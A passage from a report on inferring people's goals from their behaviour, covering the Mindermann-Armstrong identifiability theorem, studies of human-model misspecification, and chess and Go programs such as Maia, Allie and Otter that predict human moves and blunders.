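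The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that always produces that policy, whatever the reward.

Mindermann and Armstrong also build some particular rivals to the explanation most of us would accept. Here they are for the child with the subtraction bug, who writes 45 for 52 − 17 but correctly writes 46 for 58 − 12:

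| What the child wants | How he chooses | How he does by his own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Subtracts the smaller digit from the larger | Fails when a column needs borrowing |
| Nothing in particular | Writes these answers whatever he wants | Cannot fail |
| Exactly the answers he writes | Always does what he wants most | Always succeeds |
| Anything except the answers he writes | Always does what he wants least | Always fails |
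| Wrong answers | Aims for the opposite of what he wants, with the same faulty method | Fails when no column needs borrowing |

Every row predicts the same answers to every subtraction problem, so giving the child more problems can't show which row is right. The last row also reverses the order of the rewards, which makes the ambiguity worse than in the Boltzmann model, where doubling the rewards didn't change their order. A system that acted on the last row would try to make sure the child got the answers wrong.

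The loss from a wrong guess could be very large. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the greatest loss possible. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) has a simpler result of the same kind. Suppose two possible worlds would leave identical records of a person's life, but the person would want different things done in each. A system that has only the record must give the same answer in both, or randomise in the same way. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 100 percent, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A longer record of the same kind doesn't change this, but reliable statements from the person, experiments, or good reasons to rule out one of the worlds could.

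Economists have the same problem when they study whether the state should overrule people's choices. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) considers a planner who can require everyone to have one treatment or let each person choose. If 30 percent choose treatment B, we don't know how many chose it because it suits them and how many by mistake. The paper criticises research on such policies for not dealing with this problem.

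### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

The rows of the table are not equally believable, and a natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. This is Occam's razor, and it works well elsewhere in science. The theorem alone has no answer to it, since the planner in its proof might be absurdly complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong's main contribution is an argument that simplicity doesn't help, where simplicity means a short description length. It has four steps:

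1. Running a planner on its reward gives the policy. So a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the middle three rows of the table. Those rows are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Two minus signs turn the first row into the last. Those two are about equally simple.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable contains information that isn't in the policy, so it is probably longer than the middle rows.

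They prove the first three steps for any programming language in which these basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture. To support it, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of what those people wanted has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. The prices don't settle that, and people disagree about such things. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

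The fourth step is the least certain, but the argument does not need most of it. Even if the reasonable explanation is as short as the other explanations, it only ties with them, and the third step shows that it ties with its exact opposite.

We can use simplicity to infer what procedure produces a person's behaviour, but not which part of that procedure is the goal. For example, "He wants the right answer but subtracts the smaller digit from the larger" is shorter than a list of every answer the child would give. But the program for "he wants nothing in particular" doesn't have to be a list either, because it can contain the same subtraction procedure with no part labelled as a goal.

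People can often work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that don't come from observation. Their result therefore doesn't rule out inferring goals, but a system needs some normative assumption before it starts. The practical question is how little it can assume and still infer them.

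### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people plan. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and each type also had a noisy version. From 8,000 examples of behaviour, a neural network had to learn both how the person planned and what they wanted. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred goal and measured how much of the true reward this earned.

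Under the first normative assumption, the network was given the person's goal in 7,000 of the examples, and it earned 89.5 percent of the possible reward on average in the rest. Under the second, that people are close to optimal, the network was given no goals but began as an optimal planner, and it earned 86.4 percent. Assuming the Boltzmann model without learning anything about the person's biases earned 79.7 percent, and assuming perfect rationality earned 67.0 percent. With neither normative assumption, the network that learned the planner and the goal together earned 2.6 percent, close to what a randomly chosen goal would earn, as the theorem leads one to expect.

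The same experiment also measured how well each version predicted the person's moves after the walls had shifted. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Planner | Share of true reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
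| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network predicted the person's actions most accurately, even though it had almost no information about what the person wanted. Predictions were least accurate with the method that recovered the goal almost perfectly. The accuracy figures need some caution, because several moves are often equally good and a planner can't predict which one the person will take. Even so, the results are a very clear example of accurate prediction with almost no information about the goal.

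Shah and colleagues had disappointing results for a different reason. Learning the biases helped, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurt more. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by not modelling the planner. They trained a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples where the goal was known, and it scored almost perfectly on the same grids for every type of person.

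Another test of the method used a simulated robot arm that only gestured towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A robot trained on the goals that the network inferred from these gestures closed 82 percent of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90 percent for a robot trained on the true goals. Copying the gestures achieved nothing. But the network had learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In a test with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the score to 2 percent. The method also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples.

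Researchers can easily supply the true goals of simulated people because they choose those goals themselves. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ask how experimenters would know the true goals of real people. If the experimenters infer those goals from what people do or report, they have already used a model of human error, and if that model is wrong, the system will learn the same mistake.

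Researchers can sometimes design an experiment so that they know what a person wants. Filan mentions economists who pay people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning as one. The method assumes only that people prefer a ticket to nothing. It's a clever solution for a laboratory, but the biases people show with lottery tickets may differ from those they show when choosing a career. Shah and colleagues admit that even their own assumption, that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, is strong.

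### When irrational choices reveal more

More encouragingly, Chan and colleagues found that if we know how a person goes wrong, their mistakes can reveal more about their goals than perfect choices would.

In the Boltzmann model, a person's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who always picks the better option will pick it whether it is better by 1 or by 2, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Someone with β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time if the difference is 1 and 88 percent if it is 2. If we know their β, we can work out the difference from how often they pick it.

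The same thing happened with simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whether or not they liked speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. A system that learned nothing about which of four possible preferences a driver had would have a log loss of 1.386 nats. The loss was 1.383 after observing the far-sighted drivers and 0.690 after observing the short-sighted ones, which is about as good as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

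Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight could reveal more about what the simulated agent wanted than perfect rationality did, if the bias had the right strength. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

All of this depends on having the right error model. When the system treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. It did much better when it knew the type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. So an approximate error model may be enough, but Chan and colleagues say that extracting the extra information from irrational behaviour still requires a precise one. They assume the planner is known, so their result doesn't answer Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, which is about an unknown planner.

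### How wrong the human model can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that no realistic model of people will be entirely right. It therefore matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the goals we infer from it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary, a goal inferred with the Boltzmann model leads to the right behaviour if the real person takes the best action more often than any other, regardless of the exact pattern of their mistakes. This result applies to a child who sometimes makes mistakes, but not to one whose usual answer is wrong.

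Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one hopeful one. The discouraging one applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. However close the assumed model is to the real person, as measured by KL divergence in every situation and for every goal, the inferred goal can still be badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But the proof needs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, which seems right.

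The hopeful result rules such people out. It assumes roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Then, on average over possible sets of data,

squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the model

where c is a constant that is larger when different goals lead to more distinct behaviour. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption, but in their simulations with short-sighted people, people with false beliefs and people still learning the task, small errors in the model led to small errors in the goal.

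They also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They trained an imitator on the combined games, treated it as the true human policy, and tried to infer the goal, which was the position of the landing pad. The estimated position steadily improved as they made the assumed model more like the imitator, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred goal.

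This is good evidence that better error models are worth having, though it comes from ten people and a goal that is a single number. The hopeful result also assumes that only one goal fits the data best once the human model is right. The divergence in the formula compares what the person does with what the model predicts given the person's true goal, so nobody can calculate it without already knowing that goal. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew the goal because they had chosen the landing pad's location.

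## Strong players and good predictors: the evidence from chess and Go

Almost everyone who plays chess or Go is trying to win, so when a program mispredicts a move, the error is usually about how the player chooses, not what the player wants. This makes board games a good test of whether a program that plays well also predicts people's moves well.

### Two Go networks with the same design

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared two neural networks with the same architecture. The first belonged to AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. The second learned to predict human moves from games played on an online Go server.

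The researchers tested both networks on games between professionals. The human-trained network's top guess matched the professional's move 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network. But the self-taught network played far better. When each network guided a program that looked ahead before moving, the self-taught program was beating the other within 24 hours of starting to train. The paper also reports that the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

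AlphaGo Zero played better than the human-trained network but was slightly worse at predicting human moves. It had never seen a human game, and a random guess among a few hundred legal moves would almost never be right, so a program could get most of the human-trained network's accuracy just by knowing how to play Go well. A larger self-taught network reached 51.3 percent after 40 days of training, though Silver and colleagues report no human-trained network of that size for comparison.

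The comparison may also understate how well a network trained on human games can predict professionals' moves. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, and it correctly predicted 60.4 percent of moves in other games from the same server. It might have predicted professionals' moves better if it had learned from professional games.

### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weak person

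Professionals often find the best move, which helps a strong program predict them. Ordinary players are a harder test. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used games from Lichess, a free chess website, in which both players had ratings in the same 100-point range. They made nine test sets of 10,000 games each, with ratings from the 1100s to the 1900s. They dropped each player's first five moves, which people often play from memory, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left, when people may play almost at random. This left about 500,000 positions in each set.

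Chess websites usually create weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine searches. If weak players differed from strong ones only in looking less far ahead, an engine with the right limit would predict their moves well. Researchers tested this with 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, limited to search depths from 1 to 15. The versions matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves.

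Every version of Stockfish predicted players more accurately the higher their rating. The depth-15 version was 5 percentage points more accurate on players rated in the 1900s than on those rated in the 1100s. Depth 1 predicted better than depth 5, but the deepest search did best overall. Even for a fairly weak player, the strongest version was usually the best predictor, although it played far better than that player.

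McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared human moves with those of eight versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training. The strongest version matched up to 46 percent of the human moves. A version with less training matched about 40 percent whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it didn't resemble players at any particular level.

Neither method of weakening an engine made it play badly in the ways people do. An engine with a shallow search still checks the moves within its range thoroughly, while a person might miss an obvious reply but see a familiar attack many moves ahead.

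Maia learned the human ways from human games. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each rating range, on 12 million games each. Here is where some of the programs did best:

| Program | Players it predicted best | Accuracy on those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900s | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900s | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900s | 41.1% |
| Leela, early in training | 1100s | 26.3% |
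| Leela, late in training | 1400s | 40.2% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900s | 46.0% |
| Maia for the 1100s | 1200s | 50.8% |
| Maia for the 1500s | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia for the 1900s | 1900s | 52.9% |

Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated near those it had learned from, usually one range higher, and less accurate for players rated further above or below. Even Maia's worst result, 46 percent when the version for the 1900s predicted players in the 1100s, equalled the best result of any engine on any group. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with one clearly best move as in positions with several good ones.

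Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when the researchers had it look ahead at just ten continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero's strength depends on this kind of search, so a technique that makes a program play much better can also make it a worse predictor.

### From 51.6 to 57.1 percent

The nine versions of Maia learned separately, so their predictions were sometimes inconsistent. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, that slightly better players would blunder, and that still better players would find it again. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single model, Maia-2, that takes both players' ratings as input. Its probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 percent of a random sample of positions, compared with 1 percent for the original Maia. Perplexity also fell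 from 4.67 to 4.07.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, presented Allie, which treats a chess game like a text. Each move is a token, and the program predicts the next one from all the moves so far. They began with the weights of GPT-2, an ordinary language model, and trained it on 91 million games of blitz, a fast form of chess. They also assembled a test set of 884,049 positions from other blitz games, again leaving out opening moves and moves made in severe time trouble. Monroe and colleagues later used the same positions to test Maia-3, so we can compare the programs directly:

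| Program | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, middle version | 23 million | 56.6% |
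| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

The comparison in the first two rows may be a little unfair. The original Maia has no version for players rated above the 1900s, but the test set includes much stronger players. Tang and colleagues focused on rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and Maia-2 scored 53.25 percent on their own test set.

GPT-3.5 predicted people's moves better than either of the first two Maias, which is surprising because OpenAI never intended it to play chess. Zhang and colleagues gave it the moves so far in standard notation and asked it to continue. Its training text may have included a great many chess games.

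Search slightly improved Allie's predictions, although it had made Maia's worse. The improvement came at ratings of about 2300 and above, where players presumably calculate more. Allie's search also stays close to the moves the model predicts people will play, which limits the harm to its predictions at lower ratings.

Larger models weren't the main reason for the progress. The smallest Maia-3 nearly matches Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues had found that doubling Allie's size raised its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while halving its training data lowered it by 1.0. They concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit. Maia-3 learned from two and a half years of games, compared with one year for Allie, but it also has a different design, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the extra games from that of the design.

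### How Maia-3 predicts a move

Maia-3 turns a position into a probability for each move in four steps:

1. **It describes each square.** For each of the 64 squares, twelve zeros and ones record which kind of piece stands there, if any (six kinds for each side). It adds the same information for the seven previous positions, making 96 numbers per square. The board always appears from the side of the player about to move.
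2. **It adds the players' ratings.** The program has learned one list of 128 numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and it blends them in proportion. A player rated 1500 gets 70 percent of the first list and 30 percent of the second. Each square receives a blended list for both players, which brings the total to 352 numbers.
3. **It combines information from different squares.** In each of eight layers, the program updates its description of every square by drawing on the others, with more weight on some than on others. This is called attention, and language models use it to relate words to one another.
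4. **It scores the moves.** For every pair of squares, it calculates a score for moving a piece from the first to the second. This gives 4,096 scores, plus extra ones for the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

The main novelty is in the third step. A bishop can cross between opposite corners of a chessboard in one move, even though no two squares are farther apart. A program that treats nearby squares as the most closely related will handle this badly. Maia-3 therefore adds two weights. The first depends on what is on the two squares, and the second depends on where the squares are relative to each other and on a compressed summary of the whole position.

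Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The first weight is higher for important pieces, and the second is higher for squares a rook's move away. Together they pick out a black knight on c5, which is pinned, meaning moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. When the researchers replaced the second weight with a simpler way of representing position, the accuracy of the smallest model fell from 55.4 to 54.7 percent.

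Like the original Maia, Maia-3 doesn't look ahead, so any information it has about a move's consequences comes from patterns in the games it was trained on.

### How much of the other 43 percent could anyone predict?

Maia-3 captures much more about human play than an accuracy of 57 percent suggests. The smallest version has an average log loss of 1.39 nats, equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among four moves, while a typical position has about 30 legal moves. The remaining question is how much further a perfect predictor could narrow the choice.

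One clue comes from comparing players of different strengths. *Matilda* (2026) includes a test of three models on rapid games:

| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 23 million parameters | Maia-3, 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

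The larger Maia-3 model was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one on the weakest players, but 2.4 points more accurate on players rated 2500 to 2800. Monroe and colleagues saw the same pattern in blitz. They think weak players are simple to model but inconsistent, so much of the remaining error is irreducible and a better model has little left to learn. They think strong players are more consistent but choose moves for more complicated reasons, which leaves more for a better model to learn. Maia-3's accuracy falls above a rating of about 2600, and the researchers don't know whether the highest achievable accuracy also falls or keeps rising.

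This explanation is plausible, but larger models may also fail to improve because they lack information, like the predictor without clock times in the earlier example. When Monroe and colleagues gave the smallest Maia-3 the seven previous positions as well as the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0 to 55.4 percent. The gain was largest for weaker players, whom larger models had barely helped. Dziwniel and Lu trained two versions of a similar model, and the one given the players' clock times and recent pace was right 56.19 percent of the time, against 55.46 percent for the other. So at least some of the apparent randomness in players' moves was due to missing information.

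Positions that many people have faced give a more direct measure of the ceiling. As in the example with b6, if a predictor knows only the position and the player's rating, its accuracy can at best equal the share of players who choose the most popular move. Averaging this share over many positions gives the highest accuracy that any such predictor could reach.

Chacoma and Billoni (2024), in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players*, came close to measuring this. They collected 7,000 games, from beginners' online games to world championships, and found the positions that occurred more than once. For each move played in these positions, they calculated the share of players who chose it. The shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100 percent, apart from a peak near 100, where everyone had played the same move. The peak was higher for stronger players, which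 fits the idea that they are more consistent.

We can't infer the ceiling from these figures. Positions that recur in a few thousand games come mostly from the opening, which prediction tests leave out. The counting method also exaggerates agreement. Chacoma and Billoni included a move only if it led to a position that occurred at least twice, so when just two players had reached a position, their choices counted only if they had made the same move.

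McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had much more data, including positions that hundreds of people had faced. But they used those positions to predict where a large share of players would blunder, not to estimate the ceiling.

An estimate wouldn't require hundreds of players in each position. Let *A* be the probability that two randomly chosen players make the same move in a position, and let *M* be the share who choose the most popular move. Then

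A ≤ M ≤ √A

*A* is the sum of the squared shares of all the moves. It is at most *M*, because no share is larger than *M* and the shares add up to 1, and at least *M*², because *M*² is one of the squares in the sum. In the earlier example, where players chose three moves 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, *A* is 38 percent and its square root is 62 percent. The true ceiling, 50 percent, lies between them.

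The same limits hold for averages over many positions. If pairs of similar players agreed 45 percent of the time, the ceiling for a predictor with no further information about them would be between 45 and 67 percent. That range is wide, but it would rule out an accuracy of 80 percent. It is hard to find enough matching positions after the opening, though, and without them nobody can say how much of the missing 43 percent is irreducible.

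### Engines are hard to predict too

Engines aren't fully predictable either, so human inconsistency may not be the only cause of low accuracy. Monroe and colleagues trained several small networks, with 2.5 to 4 million parameters, to predict the moves Leela chose in games against itself. The networks predicted 56.6 to 58.5 percent of the moves correctly, only slightly better than the smallest Maia-3 does with people's moves. The researchers say the highest possible accuracy is well under 100 percent, because Leela's self-play involves some randomness and many positions have several best moves.

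The comparison wasn't controlled, since the positions were different and a larger network would probably predict Leela better. But it shows that 57 percent accuracy isn't enough to conclude that people are unusually hard to predict.

Strong engines also disagree with each other. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela they tested chose the same move in only 47 percent of positions. Leela matched the moves of players rated in the 1900s almost as often, at 46 percent. So a person who chooses a different move from an engine hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

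Leela matched the strongest Maia more often, choosing the same move 63 percent of the time. This may be partly because Maia and Leela use similar networks. Maia's top prediction is also the move it estimates to be most popular among similar players, so it leaves out many of the slips individual players make.

When one move is much better than the rest, a strong engine can predict strong players' moves very well. Chacoma and Billoni used Stockfish to measure the gap between the best and second-best moves in games from world and European championships. In positions where the gap was larger than average, the eventual winners played the best move more than 90 percent of the time after the opening. This figure somewhat overstates how often strong players find the best move, because players who missed such moves were less likely to win. Beginners also found the best move more often when the gap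 was larger, but less reliably.

### Can the same program do both?

Monroe and colleagues also used the design behind Maia-3 to improve Leela, raising its playing strength by more than 100 Elo points. Versions of Leela with this design won several computer tournaments that included Stockfish. The researchers conclude that human compatibility and strong performance "need not be opposing goals".

This is true of the design, because a good way of representing a chessboard helps a program learn from any kind of chess game. But the stronger Leela learned from an engine's games and Maia-3 learned from people's, so they are different networks that produce different outputs.

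*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) connects playing well and predicting human moves more directly. Siu and Istead took a strong, already trained Leela network, left its parameters unchanged, and attached a second network. The second network takes a written description of the players and the game, including the players' ratings, and adjusts Leela's internal calculations. Only the added parts learned from human games. They report that the combined system was competitive with specialised predictors of human moves.

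Leela's network therefore already contained much of the chess knowledge that a predictor needs, but it still had to learn from human games how people choose. Wizwand's benchmark list *Chess Move Prediction on M1 first 10 plies omitted* (2026) shows that recent Leela networks without that training match only about 43 percent of human moves. That is no better than the best Leela version's 46 percent in 2020, though the test positions may differ.

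A program can predict strong players' moves well without playing as well as they do. Allie without search predicted strong players' moves better than Maia did, but in games on Lichess it scored only 11.1 percent against players rated above 2400. It was roughly an even match for players rated below 2100. A single mistake that loses a piece can decide a game, even though an occasional wrong prediction barely lowers accuracy over the whole game.

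### What made prediction harder

The clearest difference is where the data comes from. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play in 12 million games. They trained each version of Maia on the same number of human games, and none reached 53 percent accuracy. Leela can generate more games with more computing, but the supply of human games is limited. Zhang and colleagues had already used a whole year of blitz games from one of the largest chess websites, and they thought it would be difficult to collect ten times as many.

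Predicting human moves takes far less computation than playing well, both in training and in use. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move in its training games, whereas Maia-3 can learn from existing games.

The success rates themselves are harder to compare. We call a chess engine superhuman because it beats the best people, even if it doesn't play perfectly. But we judge a predictor by how often its guesses match what people actually did, and we don't know the highest score anyone could get. For a fair comparison, researchers would also need to ask chess players to guess other people's moves, as Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next word. Researchers didn't do that in these chess studies. If experts guessed right only 45 percent of the time, Maia-3 would be superhuman at prediction by the same standard we use for chess engines.

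## What must be known about the player: clock, history, blunders and personal style

A chess engine can find a good move from the position and a few facts that matter under the rules, such as whether each side may still castle. The move a person plays also depends on their skill, how calm they are and how much time they have left, none of which changes the best move.

Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, measured how much two kinds of extra information help. Otter is a network with 15.3 million parameters that learned from 117 million rapid games on Lichess. Kumar S compared three versions of it on the same 1.1 million positions, with 100,000 from each of 11 rating groups:

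| What the model receives | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position and players' ratings | 47.6% |
| The same, plus the last 20 moves | 52.9% |
| The same, plus the last 20 moves and the clock | 55.2% |

### The moves that came before

Kumar S concludes that models that see only the current position are limited mainly by ignoring the game's earlier moves. Tang and colleagues had left these moves out of Maia-2 because they thought their effects were small. Leaving them out reduced the compute needed for training and allowed the model to handle chess puzzles, which have no earlier moves.

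Maia-2 reached 53.3 percent on its own test without history, slightly more than Otter did with history but no clock. So lack of history can't be the main reason Otter's position-only version reached only 47.6 percent.

The tests used different data. Tang and colleagues left out each player's first five moves, while Kumar S kept them. The position-only version of Otter predicted only 39.5 percent of those moves correctly. Without them, its accuracy would be about 49.1 percent, so the opening moves explain only about a quarter of the gap.

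The opening results also suggest that the position-only version made poor use of the information it had. Adding history and the clock helped most in the first five moves, where accuracy rose by 12.6 percentage points. Kumar S takes this as evidence that even a short history reveals a player's preferences, but so early in the game, you can nearly always tell from the board which moves were played. If each side has pushed its king's pawn two squares and nothing else has moved, the history adds no information. The clock may account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

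Other researchers found smaller gains. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the original Maia each player's last six moves, which made it about 3 points more accurate. Seven past positions added only 1.4 points to the smallest Maia-3, and Monroe and colleagues found no further gain from using 31. Even without history, that model was 2 points more accurate than Maia-2 on the same test, although Maia-2 may have been at a disadvantage because it learned from slower games. History clearly helps, but the evidence doesn't show that it matters more than a better design or more suitable training data.

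Most of the benefit of history seems to come from the last few moves. When Kumar S cut the full version's history from 20 moves to 5, accuracy fell only from 55.2 to 54.0 percent. Kumar S calculates that five moves keep 84 percent of the benefit of history, but part of the benefit counted there came from the clock, which the shortened version still had.

Monroe and colleagues suggest that past moves help prediction because people form plans and reveal their weaknesses. This could explain why history helped Maia-3 most with weaker players, whose play varies more. But history helped Otter almost equally in every rating group, by 5.0 to 5.4 points, and it isn't clear why the two models differ.

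### Time on the clock

The clock added another 2.4 points to Otter's accuracy, and at least 2 points in every rating group. Kumar S didn't test a version with the clock but no history, so we don't know how much the clock would add alone. It could be more than 2.4 points if the clock and the history provide some of the same information.

Dziwniel and Lu gained only 0.7 points from clock data. The choice of test positions may greatly affect the size of such gains. The usual tests of Maia and Allie leave out moves made with less than 30 seconds remaining, which is probably when the clock matters most, and Kumar S mentions no such filter. Leaving those moves out is reasonable for comparing models of ordinary play, but it removes some of the behaviour that is hardest to predict from the position.

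Time pressure changes how much risk people take, as well as making their choices more random. Kumar S cites research by Carow and Witzig, who found that professionals short of time prefer safer moves but take more risks when they are losing. Lowering β in the Boltzmann model can't represent this, because it makes all choices more random without favouring safe ones.

A model of a person may also have to predict things that an engine looking for the best move can ignore. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie to predict how many seconds a player will think and whether they will resign. Allie treats resignation as a possible move. When it uses search, it searches more in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer.

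### Are weaker players harder to model, or only more varied?

Otter's full version was right 49.5 percent of the time for players rated below 1100, 53.5 percent for those from 1100 to 1199, and 57.4 percent for those from 1900 to 1999. It did slightly worse on players rated 2000 or above, at 56.8 percent.

A shortage of games doesn't explain the low accuracy on the weakest players. Otter's training data contained 14.3 million games in which both players were rated below 1100, but only 4.3 million in which both were rated from 1900 to 1999.

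The weakest players may simply be more varied, either because they differ from one another or because each of them is inconsistent. Suppose half of the players rated 1000 would always push the pawn to b6 in the position from the start of this report, and the other half would always capture on a6. A prediction based only on rating would be right half the time, but one that also used the individual player's habits would always be right. If every player instead chose by tossing a coin, the group's moves would look the same, but information about the individual player wouldn't help.

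Weaker players seem to differ more from one another. *Learning to Imitate with Less* adjusted a model to individual players using about 2,500 games from each. Compared with Maia-2, accuracy rose by 2.2 points for players rated up to 1600 and by 1.1 points for those above 2000. The accuracy gap between the two groups shrank from 3.6 points to 2.5, so personal habits explained some of it but not most.

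McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, found an even weaker link between a player's rating and how accurately their moves could be predicted. They trained a separate model for each of 400 players, most rated between 1100 and 2000, and rating explained only about 9 percent of the variation in accuracy. But each player had played at least 20,000 games, and someone still rated 1200 after that much practice may have much firmer habits than a beginner with the same rating.

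Weaker players are more varied, and a predictor that doesn't know them individually will treat some of their habits as randomness. Otter also puts everyone below 1100 in a single group, so it can't distinguish a complete beginner from someone rated 1090. Neither problem necessarily means that weaker players need a more complicated model.

### Predicting when someone will blunder

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict mistakes without predicting the move. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated that chance from how often players had won from positions with the same Stockfish score.

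In the first task, a network had to predict whether a particular player was about to blunder. Some versions received only the board, while others also received information such as the players' ratings, the time remaining and Stockfish's score for the position. The second task used positions that more than ten people had faced, and the network had to predict whether more than 10 percent of those people had blundered. Both test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so random guessing would be right half the time.

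| Method | One player, board only | One player, with extra information | Group, board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a combination of many decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% | not reported |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Network based on AlphaZero's design | 67.7% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| Larger version of that network | not reported | not reported | 76.9% |

The extra information raised the best result on individual players by 4 points, but this gain isn't entirely due to knowing about the player. Stockfish's score describes the position, and a network that can't evaluate positions well would benefit from it even if every player were the same.

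McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that groups may be easier to predict because combining many decisions reduces noise. That is plausible, but the group test relied on recurring positions, which come almost entirely from the beginnings and ends of games. It left out most of the middlegame, where prediction might be harder.

A move predictor could in principle also predict blunders, by adding up the probabilities it gives to the moves an engine rates as blunders. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested their move predictors on blunder prediction, but the specialised networks did far better.

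### Why the likeliest move hides mistakes

Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to their rarity, which gives them little influence on training. This may be part of the explanation, but even a perfect predictor's top guesses would contain fewer blunders than players make.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 players reach a position with one good move and six different blunders. Forty percent find the good move, and 10 percent choose each blunder. A perfect predictor gives the blunders a total probability of 60 percent, but its top guess is still the good move. If we look only at top guesses, it predicts no blunders, although 600 players make one.

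Blunders are harder to predict than good moves because players who choose well often pick the same move, while there are many ways to choose badly. Even a perfect predictor will therefore tend to score lower on blunders if we count only its top guess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia and Leela were both less accurate the worse the human move was, though Maia was almost always more accurate than Leela, even on large mistakes.

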